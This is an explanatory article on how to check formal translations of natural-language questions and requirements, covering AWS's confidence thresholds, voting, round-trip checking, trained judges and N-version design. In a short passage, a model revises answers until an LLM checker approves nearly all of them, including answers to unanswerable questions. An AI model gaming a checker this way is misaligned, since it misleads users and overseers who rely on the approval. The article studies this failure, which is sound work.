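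According to AWS, the confidence of a translation is the percentage of models that produced an equivalent one. The company running the chatbot sets a confidence threshold. If a translation falls below it, the service marks the text as ambiguous and shows up to two competing readings. It also gives up to two scenarios, which assign values to the variables to show how the readings differ. For a question like "Can they take leave?", where "they" could be any type of employee, AWS recommends asking the user to clarify. AWS says the company's own software, not the service, decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it, ask a question or fall back on a default.

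In a revised version of the 2025 paper, An, Bayless and colleagues define confidence a little differently. A translation supports a claim if the claim follows from it, even if the two aren't equivalent. Suppose two models write "full-time employees are eligible" and a third writes "full-time employees with over a year's service are eligible". The narrower claim follows from the broader one, so it gets a confidence of 3/3 although only one model wrote it. The broader claim gets 2/3. If the threshold is 3/3, the service still reports an ambiguity because the broader claim falls below it.

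The cause of the disagreement also affects what is worth repairing. An and colleagues had a language model revise rejected answers up to five times, using the service's feedback. Of the answers that were true only under some unstated condition, 69% eventually passed, compared with 25% of those with ambiguous translations. Changing the ambiguous answers often couldn't help, because the list of variables was missing one or included two that overlapped in meaning.

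### What the threshold trades

Raising the threshold withholds more results but accepts fewer translations that some of the models dispute. With three models, agreement can only be one, two or three out of three, so a threshold of 0.9 requires all three to agree and a threshold of 0.5 requires two.

An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Amazon, tested the effect on 563 questions with answers, running each three times. The answers were correct in 1,131 of the resulting 1,689 trials and faulty in 558. These are the company's own figures, from a data set that it hasn't published:

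| Rule for approving an answer | Correct answers approved | Faulty answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, no cross-check | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 7.8% |
| Two of three agree | 191 (16.9%) | 14 (2.5%) | 6.8% |
| All three agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 5.6% |

The paper's headline figure is a "soundness" above 99%, which is the share of all trials that did not end in a wrong approval. Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 trials gives 99.4%, and a service that never approved anything would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining raises the score, and explain that their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. But someone who sees an approved answer needs to know how often approvals are wrong, which is about one in eighteen (last column). Cook, one of the paper's authors, said in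 All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026) that the service can "verify accuracy by up to 99%". Readers could easily take that to mean that 99% of approvals are right, and would not guess that the service approves only about 15% of correct answers in this test.

Requiring all three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals nearly in half, to 169. If the service had used one translation and withheld approvals at random until 169 correct ones remained, about 14 wrong ones would have remained too. Most of the reduction therefore came from approving less often. In the first version of the paper, which used slightly fewer questions, the share of approvals that were wrong rose from 6.2% to 7.4% with the cross-check. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

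Lowering the threshold has a more consistent effect. In the revised test, accepting agreement between two of three models added 22 correct approvals and four wrong ones, so about 15% of the additional approvals were wrong, compared with 14% in the first version. Disputed translations thus seem less reliable than unanimous ones, though the counts are small.

The cross-check probably achieves so little partly because it covers only the conversation. The service writes the policy's rules once and checks every translation against them, so if a rule is wrong, three perfect translations will lead to the same wrong verdict. The test used rules that nobody had reviewed and faulty answers made by mechanical changes, such as removing a condition, so results with real chatbots may differ.

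### Who should decide?

The simplest way to settle a dispute between two formalizers is to bring in a third and go with the majority. The worked example from earlier shows when this is a good idea. It has 900 easy questions with an error rate of 5% and 100 hard ones with an error rate of 80%. Suppose each question has two wrong formalizations that are equally common. The expected results, rounded, are:

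| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| The first two formalizers disagree | 87 | 64 |
| The third matches a correct version | 81 | 6 |
| The third matches a wrong version | 2 | 38 |
| All three differ | 3 | 19 |

On easy questions, where most disagreements are slips, the third formalizer nearly always picks the correct version. On hard questions, six out of seven disputes that the third formalizer settles end with the wrong version. With only two formalizers, these disputes were at least visible. A majority vote also can't settle what an ambiguous text means, because even a unanimous vote about the airline's delay rule wouldn't show what the airline intended.

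When the text is ambiguous, somebody with authority over it has to decide what it means. Bayless and colleagues make the same point, and they tried this on the refund policy, where reviewing and correcting the formal rules took several hours. Afterwards the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 faulty ones, down from two. The test was small, and the reviewers had seen about two thirds of the cases while making their corrections. The review time is easier to justify for a company policy than for a single question, because the company can reuse the corrected rules in every later conversation.

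If the asker is unavailable or doesn't want to answer dozens of questions about empty words, the remaining option is to reject both formalizations and mark the question as unresolved. Dai and colleagues prefer this to accepting a doubtful formalization. An and colleagues suggest passing such cases to a customer support agent. But whether rejection protects anyone depends on what happens next. It doesn't help if the agent is overworked or the programmer ships the code without a specification.

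### Conferring and repairing

If two formalizers who disagree talk it over before anyone has compared their versions, they may write better formalizations, but their agreement will no longer be evidence that the formalizations are correct.

In the worked example, the formalizers disagree on 151 of the thousand questions. On 118 of these, one of them is right, and on the other 33 they are wrong in different ways. If they discussed every question until they agreed, and always settled on the correct version when one of them had it, they would produce about 934 correct formalizations, compared with the 816 correct ones they would have agreed on without discussion. But they would also agree on 66 wrong formalizations instead of 33, and nothing would distinguish those 66 from the rest. Even more of their agreements would be wrong if the more confident person sometimes prevailed over the one who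 was right.

The formalizers should therefore confer only after somebody has stored both original versions and recorded where they differ. They can then discuss the differences freely, and whoever uses the result will still know which questions they first disagreed on.

Repairing versions until they match has a similar effect. Suppose the two formalizers in the example discard both versions and start again whenever they disagree. They eventually agree on every question, but 9.0% of the agreed formalizations are wrong, compared with 3.9% if they try only once. Nearly all the added errors come from the hard questions, where they keep trying until they happen to make the same mistake.

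An and colleagues show how strong this effect can be in an experiment that used the same loop on answers instead of formalizations. A model revised each answer up to ten times, until a checker approved it. A single language model acting as the checker approved 42% of the original answers and 99.8% after revision. The source text couldn't answer 14 of the questions, but this checker eventually approved answers to all 14. A panel of three model judges, all of whom had to agree, approved answers to nine of them, and Amazon's own service approved an answer to one.

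Some recent systems build repair into the formalization process. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, adds repair to round-trip checking. If a formalization changes meaning when translated into English and back, the system tries to identify which translation step went wrong and repairs that step. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses the differences between several models' formulas to steer the models towards a single formula. It reached accuracies of 96.4% and 100% on two sets of test questions, so this kind of repair can produce good formalizations. But the researchers had first removed 48% of the benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies, and convergence is most misleading on ambiguous questions, because the models can converge on one reading without anyone having chosen it.

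When formalizations disagree, repairs should follow the asker's verdict on an example where they give different answers. This moves the repaired formula closer to what the asker wants, at least for that case. Changing one formula to match another makes the two more alike but may not bring either closer to the intended meaning. The asker's answer can then be added to the text of the question, and two new formalizers who have seen neither the old versions nor the argument can work from the revised text.

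## Which errors remain when the formalizations agree, and what else could catch them?

Formalizers who never see each other's work still start from the same question, usually share a vocabulary, and often use the same software library. If they are language models, they probably also share much of their training data. A mistake in any of these can end up in every formalization, and comparing them won't reveal it. Other checks, such as translating the formula back into English, training a model to judge it, or asking an expert to read it, catch some of these mistakes but not all.

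### What separate formalizers share

If the question misstates what the asker wants, every faithful formalization repeats the misstatement. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, found a likely example among 64 published safety requirements for a dialysis machine. One requires the software to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in a blood line falls below a lower limit. Under another, the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. Taken literally, the second requirement rules out the only condition that would trigger the alarm. Its author may have meant it as a rule for setting the limit, but two people who formalize the sentence as written will agree. Hall and Eiers found the overlap by using a solver to test whether each requirement already follows from the others. They treat such a result as a reason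 for an engineer to look, because the overlap may be deliberate.

Rewriting a question to end a disagreement can also introduce a misstatement. In Hall and Eiers's system, a language model rewrites an ambiguous requirement until five separate formalizations agree. In one requirement, a pump delivers an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume", which the model changed to "at exactly the set rate". The formalizations now agree, but the option of setting a volume is gone. The system shows the new text to a user, who would have to notice the omission.

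A fixed vocabulary causes shared errors when it lacks a concept the question needs. The 85 variables for the dialysis machine describe its state at a single moment, so every formalizer has to write the same formula for "the blood pump stops and remains stopped" as for "the blood pump is stopped now". To see which mistakes a comparison would detect, Hall and Eiers altered each of the 64 requirements by hand, formalized the altered text and compared the result with the original formula. They detected 63 of the changes. The remaining change made no difference to the formula, because the vocabulary couldn't express it. In a larger test, they detected 249 of 256 changes based on reported failures of dialysis machines. Both tests used the original formula as a trusted reference.

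Library conventions are harder to notice because the formula looks right. In Lean, dividing a real number by zero gives zero, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose a question asks for all real numbers x with

(x² − x)/x = 0

Suppose a question asks which real number x satisfies x²/x = x². The intended answer is 1, because the left side has no value when x is 0. In Lean, 0/0 is 0, so a literal formalization also admits 0. Similarly, "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is true in ordinary arithmetic but false for Lean's natural numbers, where 3 − 5 = 0. Two formalizers who copy these expressions into Lean will agree with each other. Writing one version in Isabelle wouldn't help, because Isabelle has the same two conventions. Testing the equation at x = 0 reveals the problem if the tester works out the expected answer by hand.

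Formalizers also pick up shared habits from textbooks. Textbooks differ on whether 0 is a natural number, so "the smallest natural number that equals its own square" can mean 0 or 1. Formalizers who learned from the same books will probably agree, even if the asker meant the other number. Training data plays the same role for language models. Hall and Eiers note that a model tends to resolve an ambiguity in favour of the reading most common in its training data, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

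Formalizers may also copy errors from an earlier formalization. The exercises in ProofNet originally came with formalizations in Lean 3, an older version of the language. Poiroux and colleagues examined two published Lean 4 versions and found that both were direct translations from Lean 3 with minimal changes. These versions had 118 flawed entries (31.8% of the total), and researchers were already using them to score AI systems. Any mistake carried over from Lean 3 would appear in both versions, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal it.

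Such mistakes can spread further through training. Lean Workbook, a set of about 57,000 pairs of statements and formalizations, started from a model trained on ProofNet and another benchmark. A formalizer trained on Lean Workbook could therefore repeat a mistake from ProofNet and appear correct when its output is compared with the flawed reference.

### Translating back and formalizing again

Round-trip checking starts with a single formalization. A model translates the formula back into English without access to the original question, and a separate model call formalizes the English. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

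Amrollahi and colleagues tested this in April 2026 on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using a fixed vocabulary for each subject. If the two formulas differed, a model checked the three translations in order and repaired the first one it considered faulty, up to three times.

| Rules and model | Equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
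| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at locating errors. Its diagnoses placed the error in the initial formalization 83% of the time for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules, mostly because it was instructed to check that step first. When Claude diagnosed the errors and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the final rates rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

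These rates don't measure how many formalizations were right. Amrollahi and colleagues separately had a small language model compare each rule with its back-translation. Before repair, 258 of the 453 results in the table passed the equivalence check, and the small model flagged 86 back-translations as contradicting the rule or unrelated to it. After repair, 378 passed, but the model still flagged 80. Its judgements of legal text are unreliable, but the number of flags should have fallen further if repair had corrected many misreadings.

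One explanation is that Claude traced more than half of its failures to the last translation, and repairing that step changes only the formula used for checking. The initial formalization, which is the one people will use, stays the same. The check can therefore fail when the initial formalization is right. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formalizations without seeing the solver's verdicts. He or she found small errors in one of the 14 that had passed and three of the 11 that had failed, so the other eight failures were false alarms. A difference in error rates at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

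Hall and Eiers used the same check in May 2026 on 144 requirements for a pump that lets patients give themselves pain medication. The formulas were equivalent for 135 requirements at first, and for all 144 after one round of repair. The mismatches included confused alarm codes and missing "otherwise" clauses. Again, the final result means that, after the repair, every formula translated into English and back was equivalent to the original. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that their method doesn't directly measure whether a formalization matches what the requirement's author intended.

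The list question shows how an error can survive. Suppose the model begins with the permissive formula:

r = −1 ∨ (descent(r, a) ∧ last(r, a))

The permissive formula translates correctly into English as "the answer is −1, or it is the index of the last drop". Formalizing that sentence correctly gives the permissive formula again, so the solver finds no difference. The initial formalization omitted the condition on −1, and the later steps can't restore it because they don't use the original question.

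The effect on the error rate is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of initial formalizations that are wrong, w the share of wrong ones that pass the round trip, and c the share of correct ones that pass. Then

P(wrong | passed) = pw / (pw + (1 − p)c)

If w and c are equal, the result is p, so passing the check is no evidence that the formalization is right. With perfect translators, both would equal 1. Round-trip checking therefore works only to the extent that wrong formulas are harder to translate than correct ones, and it may become less useful as models translate better.

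In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) used small language models to run round-trip checks on correct formulas for simple English sentences and on copies with a single change, such as a reversed implication or a removed "not". On one benchmark, 90.3% of the correct formulas and 78% of the altered ones passed; on another, 94.2% and 84% did. If 12.5% of formalizations were wrong initially, as in the earlier worked example, about 11% of those that passed these checks would still be wrong. Larger models might do better, and round-trip checking often matched or beat voting in the programming experiments of Dai and colleagues.

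Round-trip checks also miss ambiguity. All 64 dialysis requirements passed one, apparently in their original wording. Yet when Hall and Eiers had the model formalize each requirement five separate times, the results differed for 12 of them. For example, one requirement sets an alarm threshold for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the next sets another for "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which threshold applies at exactly 200. Once the initial formula includes or excludes 200, an accurate translation will preserve that choice. Separate formalizers can make different choices, and comparing their formulas then reveals the ambiguity.

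### Judges, grammars and experts

A model can read the question and the formula together and judge whether they match, instead of writing a second formula. Clark and Katz tried this with three small models on 2,000 long sentences, half of them paired with a wrong formula. The best model accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. A majority vote among the three rejected even fewer of the wrong ones, 26.8%, because the models all tended to accept.

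Training makes a model considerably better at judging formalizations. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a formula correctly formalizes a problem. A solver produced the training labels by comparing each formula with a reference formalization. The trained model needs no reference. Its score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

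The test used 950 model-written formalizations, of which 260 were wrong but gave the same solver result as the reference. Singh and colleagues report how often each method ranks a correct formalization above a wrong one; guessing would score 0.5. The judge scored 0.961, and agreement among five formalizations scored 0.863. On a separate set of 488 formalizations, the judge scored 0.950 and round-trip checking only 0.578. Some of the problems had appeared in training, but removing them lowered the judge's 0.961 only to 0.955.

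The judge did less well on unfamiliar kinds of logic problem, scoring between 0.642 and 0.964. Using it to choose one of five existing formalizations to answer a question was also slightly less accurate than a simple vote on the answers.

A more basic limit is that the judge learned to predict agreement with a reference. On a set of disputed cases, it scored 0.907 at that task but only 0.679 at predicting what a panel of language models took the text to mean. An ordinary language-model judge scored 0.778 at predicting the panel's readings. If the references contain errors, as nearly a third of ProofNet's did, training a judge on them may teach it to approve those errors.

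Clark and Katz replaced the second language model with a hand-written grammar of English. Their program uses the grammar to derive a sentence's possible logical readings, and a solver compares each reading with the model's formula. This is an unusually strong form of forced diversity, because the grammar doesn't learn from the text that language models train on. The program judged all 2,000 long sentences correctly. It also agreed with the benchmarks on at least 99.7% of the formulas that language models wrote for both these sentences and three established benchmarks.

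However, the sentences were simple and regular, and Clark and Katz had to adapt the program to each benchmark's naming conventions. On one benchmark, it gave no verdict on 22% of the correct formulas. It can also accept readings that the grammar allows but people rarely intend. In five cases, it accepted "no A is P" as a formalization of "some A is not P".

Experts can use knowledge that none of these programs have, including what Lean does with 0/0. Their accuracy is harder to measure because someone has to know the right answers independently. Poiroux and colleagues judged every model-written formalization twice to reduce their own mistakes, but the later SemantEq review still changed about a fifth of the "equivalent" labels in the test part of their data. That review concentrated on doubtful cases, so this isn't a general error rate for experts, but it does show that one expert's approval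 shouldn't settle a difficult case. An expert who knows only the text also can't tell whether it says what the asker wanted.

### Several versions or one good one?

The effort spent on several formalizations could instead go into making one more carefully. Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version*, examined this choice for programs, using data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. In aviation, Boeing had relied on one exceptionally good version for the 777, while Airbus had at least partly adopted several. In the abstract, published under the title *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, he concludes that diverse versions used in parallel are significantly better than even the best single-version methods of the time. He also considers them cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

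Voting among three of the students' programs cut failures by a factor of about 19, so a single carefully written program would have to fail about 19 times less often than the average one to match the vote. Six of the programs never failed, so that reliability was possible, but nobody could have identified those six beforehand.

Critics reply that three versions also take more work. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) cites a 2001 analysis by Lui Sha of whether a team with limited development time should spend it all on one version or divide it among three, and summarizes his answer as almost always favouring one version. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, write that experiments confirm the advantage of diverse software "on average". But in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the single versions had received no extra effort. Whether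 three versions beat one that took three times as long depends on how much the extra time improves reliability, which the students' data can't show.

Voting helped the coding agents of 2026 much less than it helped Hatton's programmers, so a single version only had to be about three times as reliable as the average to match a vote. The OpenAI Codex versions all met that standard, since none of them failed. Choosing a better model, an option Hatton's programmers didn't have, can improve reliability more than a vote among weaker models.

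However, generating extra versions now uses very little of the budget. Poiroux and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ProofNet from 31.0% to 45.1% by generating fifty attempts, discarding those that Lean rejected as malformed, and choosing the one whose wording was most similar to the others. Discarding malformed attempts was essential to the gain. In a test with smaller models, choosing by logical equivalence did no better than choosing by wording.

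The main constraint today is the time of people who can tell whether a formalization is right. In the worked example with a thousand questions, one formalizer gets 125 wrong. Suppose an expert has time to read 151 formalizations and always recognizes a mistake. Reading 151 at random would find about 19 of the errors. If a second formalizer works on the same questions, the two disagree on 151 of them, and reading the first formalizer's versions of those finds about 92 errors, nearly five times as many. The second formalizer's versions are easy to produce, and they help the expert find errors even if nobody uses them as answers.

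To find the remaining 33 errors, the expert would have to read the formalizations of all 849 questions where the two agree. Tests aimed at what formalizers have in common may be a better use of the expert's time.

### Which check catches which error

Few studies have measured these checks separately for each kind of error, so most of the table follows from how the checks work.

| Error | Checks that can catch it | Checks that usually miss it |
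|---|---|---|
| One formalizer's slip | comparison with a separate formalization, trained judge, expert | round trip, if the translations are accurate |
| Formula that is malformed or hard to interpret | Lean's own checks, round trip | – |
| Ambiguous text read in only one way | separate formalizers who read it differently | round trip |
| Question that misstates the asker's intention | the asker's verdict on concrete cases, tests for conflicts between requirements | any check that treats the text as correct |
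| Concept missing from the vocabulary | a person who compares the text with a back-translation | equivalence check, if everyone chose the same substitute |
| Library convention, such as 0/0 = 0 | boundary cases worked out by hand, expert in the library | separate formalizations in the same library, round trip |
| Habit from shared textbooks or training data | the asker's examples, a formalizer of a different kind, such as a grammar | more runs of the same model |
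| Mistake copied from an earlier formalization | new formalization written from the original text | comparison of the copies, judge trained on them |
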